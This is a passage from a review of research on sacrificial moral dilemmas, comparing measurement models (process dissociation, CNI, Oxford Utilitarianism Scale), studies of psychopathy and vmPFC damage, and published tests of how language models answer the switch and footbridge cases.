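The formulas put U (concern for outcomes) ahead of D (harm aversion), so harm aversion matters only when concern for outcomes has not determined the answer. This order follows one reading of Greene's account, in which reasoning can override an emotional response. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that people seem to notice both considerations at once. They also show that the choice of order can change researchers' conclusions.

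Assuming that harm aversion comes first changes the comparison between Ana and Ben, even though their answers stay the same. Harm aversion alone then produces the refusals on incongruent dilemmas, and D is 0.30 for both of them. They differ only in U, which is 0.86 for Ana and 0.14 for Ben, so Ben no longer appears less averse to harm than Ana.

The problem is worse for the Iowa patients, who accepted 70.5 per cent of the high-conflict harms and none of the low-conflict ones. Putting these figures into the formulas gives only rough estimates, because Koenigs's low-conflict scenarios are not matched versions of the high-conflict ones. With U first, U is about 0.70 for the patients and 0.33 for healthy people, and D is 1 or close to it in both groups. The patients then seem to have normal harm aversion and an unusually strong concern for outcomes. With D first, D is about 0.30 for the patients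 and 0.67 for healthy people, and U is 1 or close to it in both groups. The patients then seem instead to have lost much of their harm aversion.

Neither result shows which explanation is right. When respondents refuse every congruent harm, those dilemmas add no information, and the formulas' results depend only on the number of yes answers. Baron and Goodwin argue more generally that the method depends on answers that go against both norms and outcomes. If a language model refused every congruent harm, its answers would be as hard to interpret as the patients' answers.

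### The CNI model

Another weakness of process dissociation is that refusing always means doing nothing. A respondent who says no to everything gets a U of 0 and a D of 1, which looks like complete harm aversion but could also be a general reluctance to act.

In *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, published four years after the first paper, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues added scenarios in which a moral norm calls for action. The resulting CNI model estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

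In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer adapted one of these scenarios. You are a doctor during an epidemic, and the only way to make a vaccine is to infect 100 people, who will certainly die. The vaccine will save about 500 people in half of the versions and about 100 in the others. In some versions, the question is whether it is acceptable to infect the 100. In the rest, someone already plans to use the vaccine, and the question is whether it is acceptable to veto the plan.

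| Version | Outcomes favour | Norm favours | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infect 100 to save 500 | infecting | not infecting | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Infect 100 to save 100 | not infecting | not infecting | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Veto a plan that would save 100 | the veto | the veto | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |
| Veto a plan that would save 500 | no veto | the veto | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) |

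The formulas come from a decision tree. With probability C, the respondent gives the answer with the better outcome. Otherwise, with probability N, the respondent gives the answer that follows the norm. If neither outcomes nor the norm determines the answer, the respondent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. An I above 0.5 indicates a general preference for inaction. Researchers choose the values of C, N and I that best reproduce the answers to all four kinds of scenario.

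Process dissociation is equivalent to the first two rows of the table with I fixed at zero. Letting I vary changes the result for a respondent who always says no. That person refuses to infect anyone but also refuses to veto the plan, so C and N are 0 and I is 1. This matters especially for language models, since Cheung and colleagues found a stronger omission bias in them than in people. But answering yes means acting in every version, so even the CNI model cannot separate a preference for inaction from a habit of answering no.

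The original set had 24 dilemmas, six scenarios in four versions each. Gawronski, answering questions about the paper online, conceded that this was too few to fit the model to one person. Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, proposed calculating scores by subtraction instead. Their C is the average rise in acting when outcomes favour it, and their N is the average rise when the norm favours it. In place of I, they use the overall rate of acting. These scores can be calculated for a single respondent without deciding whether outcomes or norms come first. Later statistical versions of the CNI model also give estimates for individuals.

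### What people make of the scenarios

Baron and Goodwin doubt that a preference for inaction can be separated from deontology. Many deontologists hold that killing is worse than letting die, and a rule such as "first, do no harm" makes anyone who follows it reluctant to act. On this view, the I parameter captures part of what makes an answer deontological. Gawronski's group agreed that inaction can be deontological in the philosophical sense, but replied that objecting to killing and preferring inaction still lead to different behaviour. A person who objects to killing the 100 will veto the vaccine, while a person who merely avoids acting will let the plan go ahead.

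Baron and Goodwin raise a more practical objection to the veto scenarios, arguing that the duty to stop a colleague from killing is weaker than the prohibition on killing someone yourself. Changing the norm also changes the outcomes, because stopping a colleague may provoke retaliation, undermine lines of authority, or block an action the colleague had a good reason for that you do not know about. Even the numbers can be unclear, since killing 100 people to save 100 is a tie on a strict count, but the researchers score it as a case in which outcomes oppose the vaccine.

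Many participants seem to see the scenarios differently from the researchers. In Gawronski's first study, participants approved of an act in 29 per cent of answers when both the norm and the outcomes were supposed to count against it, and rejected an act in 32 per cent when both were supposed to count in its favour. Baron and Goodwin called such answers "perverse" and asked 100 people, mostly Americans, which option they thought had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. On two of Gawronski's scenarios, 26 to 40 per cent of answers were perverse by the researchers' definitions, but only 4 to 9 per cent were perverse by the participants' own judgements.

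In one of these scenarios, a foreign student has a contagious virus that is deadly to children and old people, and the only medicine that can stop it from spreading would kill the student. Several participants suggested quarantine, which removes the conflict between norms and outcomes for anyone who thinks of it. Carelessness also contributed to disagreement with the researchers' definitions, since people who answered faster disagreed more often.

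Gawronski's group replied that the model needs only a change in answers between versions, whether or not people consciously think about a norm. The group did find that one scenario, about paying a ransom for a kidnapped journalist, failed to capture the difference between the norms, and advised researchers to drop it. Nearly all of the earlier results held without it. In a second comment (2021), Baron and Goodwin replied that groups of people may differ mainly in how they interpret ambiguous scenarios. The reply from Gawronski's group is a reasonable defence of the model as a description of behaviour, but it is less helpful in a comparison with patients, where the question is why a respondent's answers differ from other people's.

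Both methods also assume that each concern is equally strong in all versions of a scenario. In the CNI model, N has to be the same for a ban on killing and a duty to stop a killing, and C has to be the same in all four versions. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested this assumption with 486 people and then with 1,040. They let participants skip a scenario when undecided, which gave them enough information to estimate separate values for the different versions.

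Separate values fitted the answers better in both experiments. N was higher for vetoes than for prohibitions, the opposite of what Baron and Goodwin's argument implies. C was close to zero when the outcome-based answer was to call a veto unacceptable, perhaps because the double negative confused people. In the first experiment, the general pattern of results was much the same with or without separate values. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer point out that the standard model's faulty assumption might distort results more in other data, and that researchers who use the model would have no way to tell. They expect process dissociation to have the same problem.

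### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

So far, "concern for outcomes" has meant choosing the option that saves more people in a story. Utilitarianism also requires equal concern for everyone, including distant strangers, even when this means great personal sacrifice. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) presented a questionnaire that measures agreement with this requirement separately from willingness to do harm.

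People taking the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale rate how far they agree with nine statements. Four measure instrumental harm, for example that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. The other five measure impartial beneficence. One of these is that a person must sacrifice a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life in an emergency.

A committed utilitarian should agree with both the statements endorsing impartial beneficence and those endorsing instrumental harm. The two scores were correlated in a sample of moral philosophers but largely independent in the general public. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm, perhaps because the same sympathy that moves someone to help a stranger also makes it hard to hurt one. Philosophers may accept both demands because they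 hold a theory that joins them, whereas most people have no such theory.

Sacrificial dilemmas hardly measure impartial beneficence, because the respondent usually gives up nothing to save the five. Patil and colleagues accept that they did not study it directly, but they maintain that answers to the dilemmas "partially but meaningfully" reflect concern for the greater good, because people who reason better have a higher U. These positions are compatible because a person can care about saving more of the strangers in a story without feeling a duty to give up a leg for one of them.

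The instrumental harm score has the same ambiguity as a count of yes answers. Someone may agree to the torture because hundreds of lives matter a great deal to them, or because the victim's pain matters little. The beneficence score helps somewhat, since a general increase in concern for others should raise it too. But it measures agreement with a principle, and people can agree without sacrificing anything. A language model's agreement is even weaker evidence of concern, because the model could never face a sacrifice such as losing a leg.

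### A respondent who lacks only harm aversion

If Ana lost only her harm aversion, her U would stay at 0.60 and her D would fall to 0 under the published version of process dissociation. She would accept all of the incongruent harms and 4 in 10 of the congruent ones, because in this model people accept a harm when neither concern stops them. The vmPFC patients do not fit this pattern, since they refused every low-conflict harm. If they have lost their harm aversion, something else must make them refuse, plausibly the explicit norms that Koenigs and colleagues suggest.

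If aversion to harm is weak, the CNI model should show normal sensitivity to consequences (C) and reduced sensitivity to norms (N). The general preference for inaction (I) might also fall, because some harm aversion is a reluctance to do the harm oneself. That reluctance stops a person from infecting the 100 but gives no reason to veto a colleague's plan to do so. Losing it would therefore make the person more willing to infect them but no more willing to veto the plan. On the Oxford scale, instrumental harm should rise while impartial beneficence stays the same.

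The table compares this profile with others that a researcher would want to rule out. The entries follow from how each tool works and are not experimental results.

| Respondent | Yes to sacrifice | Process dissociation | CNI model | Oxford scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks only harm aversion | more often | U normal, D near 0 | C normal, N low, I perhaps low | harm high, beneficence normal |
| Has only a stronger concern for outcomes | more often | U high, D normal | C high, N and I normal | harm high, beneficence probably high |
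| Says yes to everything | always | U = 0, D = 0 | C = 0, N = 0, I = 0 | both high |
| Says no to everything | never | U = 0, D = 1 | C = 0, N = 0, I = 1 | both low |

When D and U are both near zero, the low D is weak evidence of missing harm aversion, because a respondent who says yes to everything gets the same scores. Refusing every sacrifice is also ambiguous. Van Honk's amygdala patients refused nearly every sacrifice, which would force U close to zero under the published formulas. That fits his team's view that the patients could not give the five lives enough weight, but overwhelming distress at the thought of killing would also produce a U near zero.

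## How people with psychopathic traits or blunted emotion judge the dilemmas

The vmPFC patients lost their social emotions through injury. People with psychopathy are much easier to find, and some of them may have had weak social emotions from the start. They therefore offer a second test of whether a lack of emotion makes people accept sacrificing someone.

Psychologists usually assess offenders for psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. An assessor interviews the person for an hour or more, reads the case file and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 traits. The recommended threshold is 30 of the possible 40 points. Studies of students and the general public instead use questionnaires on which people rate themselves. These measure how strongly someone shows the traits but do not provide a diagnosis.

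### Offenders in the Netherlands and Wisconsin

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre with 23 other offenders there and 35 healthy men from outside. During a stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not reliably in the psychopathic group, which is some independent evidence that the psychopathic offenders had blunted emotion.

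All participants answered 21 of the scenarios Greene's team used, translated into Dutch, and the three groups answered similarly. Every group accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and the psychopathic offenders were no more willing than the others to accept either kind. They also did not differ from the others on harms that would benefit only themselves.

A null result from 14 people is weak evidence that no difference exists. The psychopathic group had the highest acceptance rate of the three groups on eight of the 11 personal scenarios in which the harm would help others, and on four scenarios the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. Cima and colleagues reasonably discounted these gaps because answers varied so much within each group, but a larger study might have found a real difference.

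Michael Koenigs, first author of the Iowa study of vmPFC patients, suspected that such comparisons mix two kinds of psychopathy. One may reflect an inborn lack of emotion and inhibition, and usually comes with little anxiety. The other may result from excessive emotion or anxiety. *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy* (Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues, 2012) compared 24 inmates of a Wisconsin prison who scored 30 or more on the checklist with 24 who scored 20 or less. The study split the psychopathic men into a less anxious half and a more anxious half. The table gives the average share of harms each group accepted.

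| Scenarios | Non-psychopathic (24 men) | Low-anxious psychopathic (12) | High-anxious psychopathic (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 impersonal | 59% | 73% | 79% |
| 14 personal | 46% | 58% | 49% |
| The 10 high-conflict ones among the personal | 61% | 74% | 63% |

Both psychopathic groups accepted impersonal harms reliably more often than the other inmates, but only the low-anxious group accepted personal harms reliably more often. Low anxiety alone does not explain this. When the researchers divided the non-psychopathic men by anxiety, both halves accepted 46 per cent of the personal harms.

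The evidence that the two psychopathic groups differ is weaker than it looks in the table. When the team compared them directly, the difference on high-conflict dilemmas was not significant (P = 0.07). It became significant only when they compared the eight least anxious men, who accepted 79 per cent, with the eight most anxious, who accepted 60 per cent. Judging by the reported statistics, both tests also appear to have counted each man's ten answers as separate observations, which makes a difference look more certain than it is.

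Koenigs and colleagues attribute the Dutch null result to a small sample and a lenient threshold, since Cima's group classed anyone with 26 points or more as psychopathic. Ten of the Wisconsin inmates scored between 26 and 29, and they accepted 59 per cent of the impersonal harms, the same rate as the non-psychopathic inmates. So the threshold may well matter for impersonal dilemmas. But the two studies hardly disagree on personal dilemmas. Taken as one group, the psychopathic men in Wisconsin accepted 54 per cent of the personal harms and the non-psychopathic men 46 per cent, which is not a reliable difference either. The Dutch team did not divide its participants by anxiety, so it could not have found an effect limited to low-anxious men.

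### Less amygdala activity, same answers

James Blair explains the emotional side of psychopathy in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*. In his model, people learn through the amygdala to associate harmful acts with victims' distress. The amygdala passes this information to the vmPFC, which steers people away from such acts. In psychopathy, both regions work poorly, so people do not firmly learn the association.

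Glenn, Raine and Schug (2009), in *The Neural Correlates of Moral Decision-Making in Psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 17 people from the community whose psychopathy checklist scores ranged from 7.4 to 32. People with higher scores showed less amygdala activity during personal dilemmas. The most manipulative and deceitful also showed less activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus. These are roughly the areas where Greene's 2001 study had found more activity for personal dilemmas.

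In a follow-up letter, *Increased DLPFC activity during moral decision-making in psychopathy*, however, Glenn, Raine and colleagues (2009) reported no significant relationship between psychopathy scores and yes answers to the personal dilemmas, even after adding more people from the same population. Higher scorers did show more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports abstract reasoning.

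The letter suggests that people with psychopathic traits may rely more on abstract reasoning about which acts society considers appropriate, and so reach the usual answer in a different way. Alternatively, the emotions that psychopathy weakens may not be needed for moral judgement, and may matter only for motivating people to act on their judgements. The data fit both explanations. They also fit a third, that few of the participants can have had psychopathy, since the highest score was only two points above the threshold. Koenigs and colleagues raise this objection to a community study by Glenn's group.

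Low amygdala activity also does not reliably predict how people judge the dilemmas. Van Honk's South African patients had damage to part of the amygdala and refused nearly every sacrifice, whereas Glenn's high scorers answered like everyone else. The amygdala helps people value outcomes as well as fear harmful acts, so impairment could shift their answers in either direction, depending on which part fails.

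### The size of the link

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) is a meta-analysis that pools 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Most used sacrificial dilemmas. The others used older tests in which people rank reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save one's wife.

Across the dilemma studies, the average correlation between psychopathy and utilitarian responses was 0.16. Differences in psychopathy therefore account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in answers, and a person's willingness to sacrifice someone is a very weak sign of psychopathic traits.

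The results by dilemma type fit poorly with the theory that psychopathy removes an aversion to personal harm. In studies that reported personal dilemmas separately, the average correlation was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. For impersonal dilemmas it was 0.09. Studies that reported only a combined score averaged 0.26, but different studies contributed to each figure, so the higher average does not mean that combining the dilemmas reveals a stronger effect.

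Individual results ranged from −0.33 to 0.38. Marshall and colleagues found no sign that this variation depended on whether the participants were prisoners, students or members of the public. Results did differ by questionnaire, averaging 0.30 in the four samples that used the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and 0.06 in the eight that used the Levenson scale, another common questionnaire. There is also weak evidence of publication bias. When the team included the studies of moral reasoning, published results averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, a difference that fell just short of significance.

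### Psychopathic traits outside prison

*The mismeasure of morals* (Bartels and Pizarro, 2011) reports one of the strongest correlations in the meta-analysis. The researchers gave 208 students 14 dilemmas and questionnaires on three traits, with items such as "I like to see fist-fights". Students with more psychopathic traits favored sacrifice more strongly (a correlation of 0.38). So did those who were more Machiavellian, meaning cynical and manipulative (0.35), and those who found life less meaningful (0.21). The link with psychopathy remained after the researchers controlled for gender and the wish to make a good impression.

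Bartels and Pizarro used this result to criticise researchers' habit of treating the utilitarian response as correct. By that standard, the callous and manipulative students would have been the best moral judges in their sample. They concluded that a utilitarian response can come from a "muted aversion to causing a person's death" as well as from careful thought about everyone's welfare, not that utilitarians are psychopaths.

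They also suggested that studies of diagnosed offenders often find nothing because offenders may try to seem average, fearing that a shocking answer will affect their treatment or release. This is plausible for any one study, but the meta-analysis gives it little support, since prisoners' results did not differ reliably from students'. The Wisconsin inmates also seem to have been fairly frank, since both the psychopathic and non-psychopathic inmates accepted most of the high-conflict harms.

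The CNI model can help separate the two sources of a yes answer. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* applied the model to 443 people in a preregistered study (the researchers recorded their plan in advance). The study measured four facets of psychopathy, usually defined as interpersonal (manipulation and superficial charm), affective (lack of guilt and empathy), lifestyle (impulsiveness) and antisocial (early and varied offending).

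People with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms (N), but psychopathy was not reliably related to sensitivity to consequences (C) or to the general preference for inaction (I). The interpersonal and affective facets were each independently associated with lower sensitivity to norms. So it made less difference to these participants whether a norm forbade the act or required it. Their greater acceptance of harm did not come from caring more about the number of people saved or from being readier to act in general.

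*Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* found the same in 869 people in China. Those high in psychopathy had a lower N (sensitivity to moral norms) but did not differ reliably in C (sensitivity to consequences) or I (preference for inaction). Process-dissociation scores showed a similar pattern, with psychopathy correlating at −0.15 with harm aversion (D) and −0.02 with concern for outcomes (U).

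This pattern is a very faint version of what we would expect from a person who lacks only harm aversion. A low N does not have to mean that a feeling is missing, because someone who simply disregards rules would also score low. The link with the affective facet favours missing feeling, while the link with the manipulative facet could fit either explanation. Other studies that divide psychopathy into parts have not settled the matter. According to *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies*, some found a link with yes answers only for primary psychopathy, the kind that low-anxious people have, others only for secondary psychopathy, and at least one for both.

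### Low concern for others and alexithymia

Psychopathy includes impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour as well as shallow emotion, so any of these may explain why people with psychopathic traits judge a dilemma differently. Studies of empathy in ordinary people test the role of emotion more directly.

Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, asked 1,339 volunteers about the switch and footbridge cases. Of these, 45 per cent would hit the switch but not push the man, 38 per cent would do neither, and 16 per cent would do both. The remaining few would push the man but not hit the switch.

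People who would do both reported less empathic concern (warmth and compassion for others in distress). They averaged 20.5 points, against 24.2 for those who would do neither and 24.7 for those who would only hit the switch. The groups did not differ reliably in perspective taking, a form of cognitive empathy. A second experiment gave 896 people the toxic hospital fumes and crying baby dilemmas and found a gap of about the same size.

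The difference in empathic concern was specific to personal harm. Those who would hit the switch had nearly the same concern as those who would not. In this respect, people with low empathic concern resemble the vmPFC patients more closely than the Wisconsin offenders do. But the difference in concern on the pushing dilemma was about half a standard deviation, so many people who would push the man are as compassionate as most who would not.

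One null result in this study fits less well with the idea of emotion as an alarm. The questionnaire also measures personal distress, the discomfort people feel when they see others suffer. If people refuse to push mainly because the thought upsets them, those who would push should have reported less distress, but they did not. They differed instead in how much they felt for the other person. However, a questionnaire about how people usually feel may miss a brief reaction to a particular story.

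Alexithymia weakens a person's grasp of feelings, so they may know that they feel bad but not whether they feel anger, sadness or disgust. In *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, 331 Italian speakers rated how appropriate it would be to push the man off the footbridge and to divert toxic fumes towards one hospital patient to save five.

People with more alexithymia found pushing the man more appropriate, and their lower empathic concern statistically accounted for the link. The evidence comes from only one personal dilemma. Participants also completed the questionnaires and judged the dilemmas in a single survey, so the analysis cannot show that alexithymia lowers empathic concern or that lower concern changes the judgement. The study also relied on people who have trouble identifying their feelings to report them accurately.

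People can accept harm in these dilemmas for reasons other than low concern for others. In *Cold or calculating?*, Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013) scanned 16 healthy people and measured two personality traits. Accepting harms that most people reject had a correlation of 0.58 with psychoticism, which despite its name covers low empathy and aggression, and 0.51 with need for cognition, the enjoyment of hard thinking. The two traits were almost unrelated to each other. People who enjoyed hard thinking tended to find their utilitarian decisions more difficult, while psychoticism was unrelated to difficulty. People high in psychoticism also showed less activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, an area tied to guilt and concern for others, when they accepted harm. The sample is too small for the exact correlations to mean much, but the two traits do look like separate reasons for accepting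 harm.

### Where psychopathy and vmPFC damage differ

Low-anxious psychopathic offenders accepted 74 per cent of the high-conflict harms, and the vmPFC patients in Iowa accepted 70.5 per cent. The similarity is misleading because the comparison groups were so different. The other Wisconsin inmates accepted 61 per cent, while healthy people in Iowa accepted roughly a third. The low-anxious offenders' odds of accepting a harm were therefore about 1.8 times those of the other inmates, while the vmPFC patients' odds were 4.7 times those of healthy people.

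The Wisconsin averages also imply that the low-anxious men accepted about 18 per cent of the harms in the four personal scenarios outside the high-conflict set, and the non-psychopathic inmates about 9 per cent. These figures are rough, and the low-anxious men's 18 per cent amounts to only about nine yes answers, but the Iowa patients gave none.

The contrast is sharper in stories that separate what a person intends from what happens. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) gave such stories to 20 psychopathic and 25 non-psychopathic offenders. The psychopathic offenders judged accidental harm more leniently than the others did, but judged failed attempts to harm about the same. The vmPFC patients in Young's earlier study had shown the reverse pattern, excusing the woman who tries to poison her friend and fails. Perhaps the patients feel too little about a bad intention, while the psychopathic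 offenders feel too little about the victim's pain.

| Test | vmPFC damage in adulthood | Psychopathy in offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal dilemmas | normal | more acceptance in Wisconsin, normal in the Netherlands |
| High-conflict personal dilemmas | much more acceptance | somewhat more, and only in low-anxious men |
| Low-conflict personal dilemmas | all refused | probably a few accepted |
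| Failed attempts to harm | unusually lenient | normal |
| Accidental harm | normal in Young's study | unusually lenient |
| Ultimatum Game | more rejections | like vmPFC patients, in low-anxious men |

The Ultimatum Game entry comes from an earlier study by Koenigs and colleagues, which found that low-anxious psychopathic offenders played much as vmPFC patients do. They take this as tentative evidence that both groups have trouble combining emotion with reasoning, but they note that vmPFC patients show much less antisocial behaviour in daily life. The offenders' greater acceptance of impersonal harms may reflect that antisocial behaviour more than emotion, since the impersonal dilemmas included lying on a tax return. A language model that accepted more harm of every kind would therefore resemble the Wisconsin offenders more than the Iowa patients.

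### Moral rules and conventions

Before researchers gave offenders trolley dilemmas, they asked whether people with psychopathy can tell a moral wrong from a breach of convention. Hitting another child, for example, is wrong in itself. A boy who wears a skirt to school breaks a convention, and most people think this would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Even young children usually draw this distinction.

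In 1995, Blair tested whether patients in psychiatric hospitals distinguished moral breaches from conventional ones. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that the law classed these patients as having "Psychopathic Disorder". Non-psychopathic participants rated the moral breaches as more serious, less permissible and less dependent on authority than the conventional ones. The psychopathic group made no such distinction. This result became standard evidence that people who lack emotion do not understand morality.

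Koenigs and colleagues explain, however, that Blair's psychopathic participants judged moral breaches normally and differed because they judged conventional ones too harshly. Someone who did not see what is wrong with hitting should have been lenient about it. These men may have condemned everything to be safe because they were trying to look good.

Cima and colleagues add two objections. The scenarios were written for children, so adults might respond differently to stories suited to their age. Young people with psychopathic tendencies also seem to make the opposite mistake, treating most breaches as permissible. A single emotional deficit would not easily explain why teenagers are too lenient and adults too strict.

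In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl addressed the problem of strategic answers. They told 109 offenders that other people considered half of the acts on a list wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which acts these were. Calling every act a moral wrong therefore no longer helped. Offenders with higher total psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others. This removes most of the support for the claim that people with psychopathy cannot recognise a moral wrong. However, some facets of psychopathy predicted performance, as did IQ, so the result does not prove that every aspect of moral understanding is intact.

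Results are similar on simpler sorting tasks. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)*, which describes a brain-imaging study of about 250 imprisoned men, notes that psychopathic people very often perform normally when classifying words such as "theft" and "charity" as right or wrong.

### Knowing and caring

If people with psychopathy can recognise wrongs, some other failing must explain why they commit so many. Cima and colleagues argue that these people know what is right but do not care. Johns and Quay wrote that psychopathic people "know the words, but not the music" in 1962, before the dilemmas were devised.

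The Dutch study supports the first half of that claim better than the second. It measured judgements, and the researchers inferred the lack of caring from the men's crimes and flat stress responses. The evidence about knowledge is also indirect, because the question was "Would you do it?", which is about conduct. A person could say, without contradicting himself, that he would push the man and that it would be wrong.

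In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 French students both what they would do and whether the action was acceptable. Students with stronger psychopathic traits differed in what they chose to do but not in what they judged acceptable. Cima's group had this difference between judgement and choice in mind, although here both were questionnaire answers from ordinary students. Question wording cannot explain why the Dutch and Wisconsin results differ, since both studies asked what the person would do. It may have contributed to Glenn's null result, because her participants judged whether an act was appropriate.

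There is also some evidence about how much people with psychopathic traits care about harm. In a separate analysis of six studies, Marshall and colleagues looked at which considerations people call relevant to right and wrong. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether someone gets hurt (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17), as well as to purity and authority. The correlation for harm is stronger than the average correlation between psychopathic traits and judgments of sacrificial dilemmas.

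Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that trolley dilemmas are a poor test of this indifference because they test abstract principles, which a person can apply without imagining how the victim feels. When Cardinale and Marsh asked separately about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress, the effect of psychopathy appeared in judgements about distress.

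Some people with psychopathic traits may have a slightly different idea of what the moral rules are, as well as caring less about following them. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, describes an experiment that asked some American participants whether they themselves found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only how much people care about the rules, they should not affect people's answers about society. The results suggested that both personal standards and beliefs about society's standards play a part in how people with these traits judge the dilemmas.

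The distinction has legal consequences. Some philosophers, including Neil Levy, have argued that people with psychopathy lack the moral knowledge that responsibility requires. Marshall's group thinks the evidence for such a deficit is too weak to support that argument. Cima's group suggests that courts should ask whether an offender acted caringly as well as knowingly.

Marshall and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may answer dilemmas much as others do because they have learned the socially appropriate response. If so, someone with very little concern for the people in the stories can still give normal answers, which limits what anyone can infer from those answers.

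## How language models answer the same dilemmas

Most of the language models in published tests endorse turning the trolley but not pushing the man. Unlike the vmPFC patients, they seem to accept high-conflict personal harm less often than healthy people do. But a few models endorse pushing, and one did so about as often as the patients accepted high-conflict harms.

### The switch and the footbridge

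Even fairly old models, like people, accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones. *A moral Turing test*, published in August 2026, gave 60 scenarios from Greene's group to 30 people and to two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003. The effect size, the gap between impersonal and personal harms divided by the spread of the answers, was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for davinci-002 and 12.11 for davinci-003. Much of this difference probably arises because repeated runs of one model vary far less than 30 different people do. But davinci-003 also accepted fewer personal harms than people did, and neither model was more willing than people to accept harm overall.

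Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (January 2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, compared ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 610 bilingual Iranians who had judged the same scenarios in Persian, English or Arabic. Depending on the language, 35 to 50 per cent of the people would push the man off the footbridge, but both models refused. In another version, 27 per cent of people chose to push the man, 34 per cent to hit a switch and 39 per cent to do nothing, while both models chose the switch. The study records only one answer per model for each scenario, so it cannot show how consistently either model refuses.

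Four other studies tested more models but had no human sample of their own. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* sent each dilemma 1,000 times to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, a "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, March 2026) repeated that test on four OpenAI models and added versions that describe the case instead of just naming it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave 100 scenarios to five newer models, three times each. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, August 2026) tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 scenarios.

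| Model | Source | Accepts the switch | Accepts pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* | 41.5% | 0% |
| o1-mini | the same | 99.2% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | Himmelreich, case described | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | the same | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini | the same | 100% | 71% |
| o3 | the same | 94% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5 | Madur | yes | no |
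| Gemini 3 Flash | the same | yes | yes |
| Ten smaller models | Singh and colleagues | over 90% of runs, all ten | nine of ten decline in most runs |
| People in 42 countries | Awad and colleagues | 81% | 51% |

GPT-4o's 41.5 per cent acceptance rate in the switch case is misleading, because it evaded the question or declined to answer in more than a quarter of its replies. It accepted every time when the case was presented in Himmelreich's wording.

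The models' reluctance to do personal harm extends beyond the footbridge. Singh and colleagues also gave them the overcrowded lifeboat and the surgeon who could kill one healthy patient for his organs. Some prompts included an instruction to put minimising the number of people harmed above everything else. Most models still refused to push, and they followed the instruction even less in the lifeboat and transplant cases. The models' training data surely includes a great deal about the footbridge, so the same reluctance in other cases is some evidence that they aren't just repeating what people have written about it, although philosophers have written plenty about the surgeon too.

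In Madur's results, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 all explained their refusal to push by objecting to using a person as a means or to intentionally killing an innocent one. Those objections also seem to apply to the loop case, where turning the trolley also uses the one person's body to stop it. Claude and GPT-5.5 refused to turn the trolley in that case, while DeepSeek and Qwen accepted turning it, as most people do. On these three cases, at least, Claude and GPT-5.5 follow the textbook principle more consistently than most people do.

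### The models that would push

Of the models in the table, o3-mini comes closest to the patients. It endorsed pushing in 71 of 100 runs, and the patients accepted 70.5 per cent of the high-conflict harms. But o3-mini's figure comes from one dilemma and the patients' from 13, and whether 71 per cent is high depends on the human sample used for comparison. O3-mini's odds of pushing are about 2.4 times those of Awad's sample, in which 51 per cent endorsed pushing, and about 12 times those of Gleichgerrcht and Young's volunteers, of whom about 17 per cent would push. The patients' odds ratio of 4.7 lies between the two, so it would be easy to find a human sample that gives o3-mini the same odds ratio as the patients.

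*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* raised the possibility that better reasoning makes models more willing to sacrifice people. This would fit Greene's account, in which slow reasoning favours saving the five. Himmelreich found some support for this possibility in the footbridge case, where the two reasoning models chose to push far more often than the other two once the prompt described the case. All four models accepted the sacrifice in the switch case, so there was no difference to explain.

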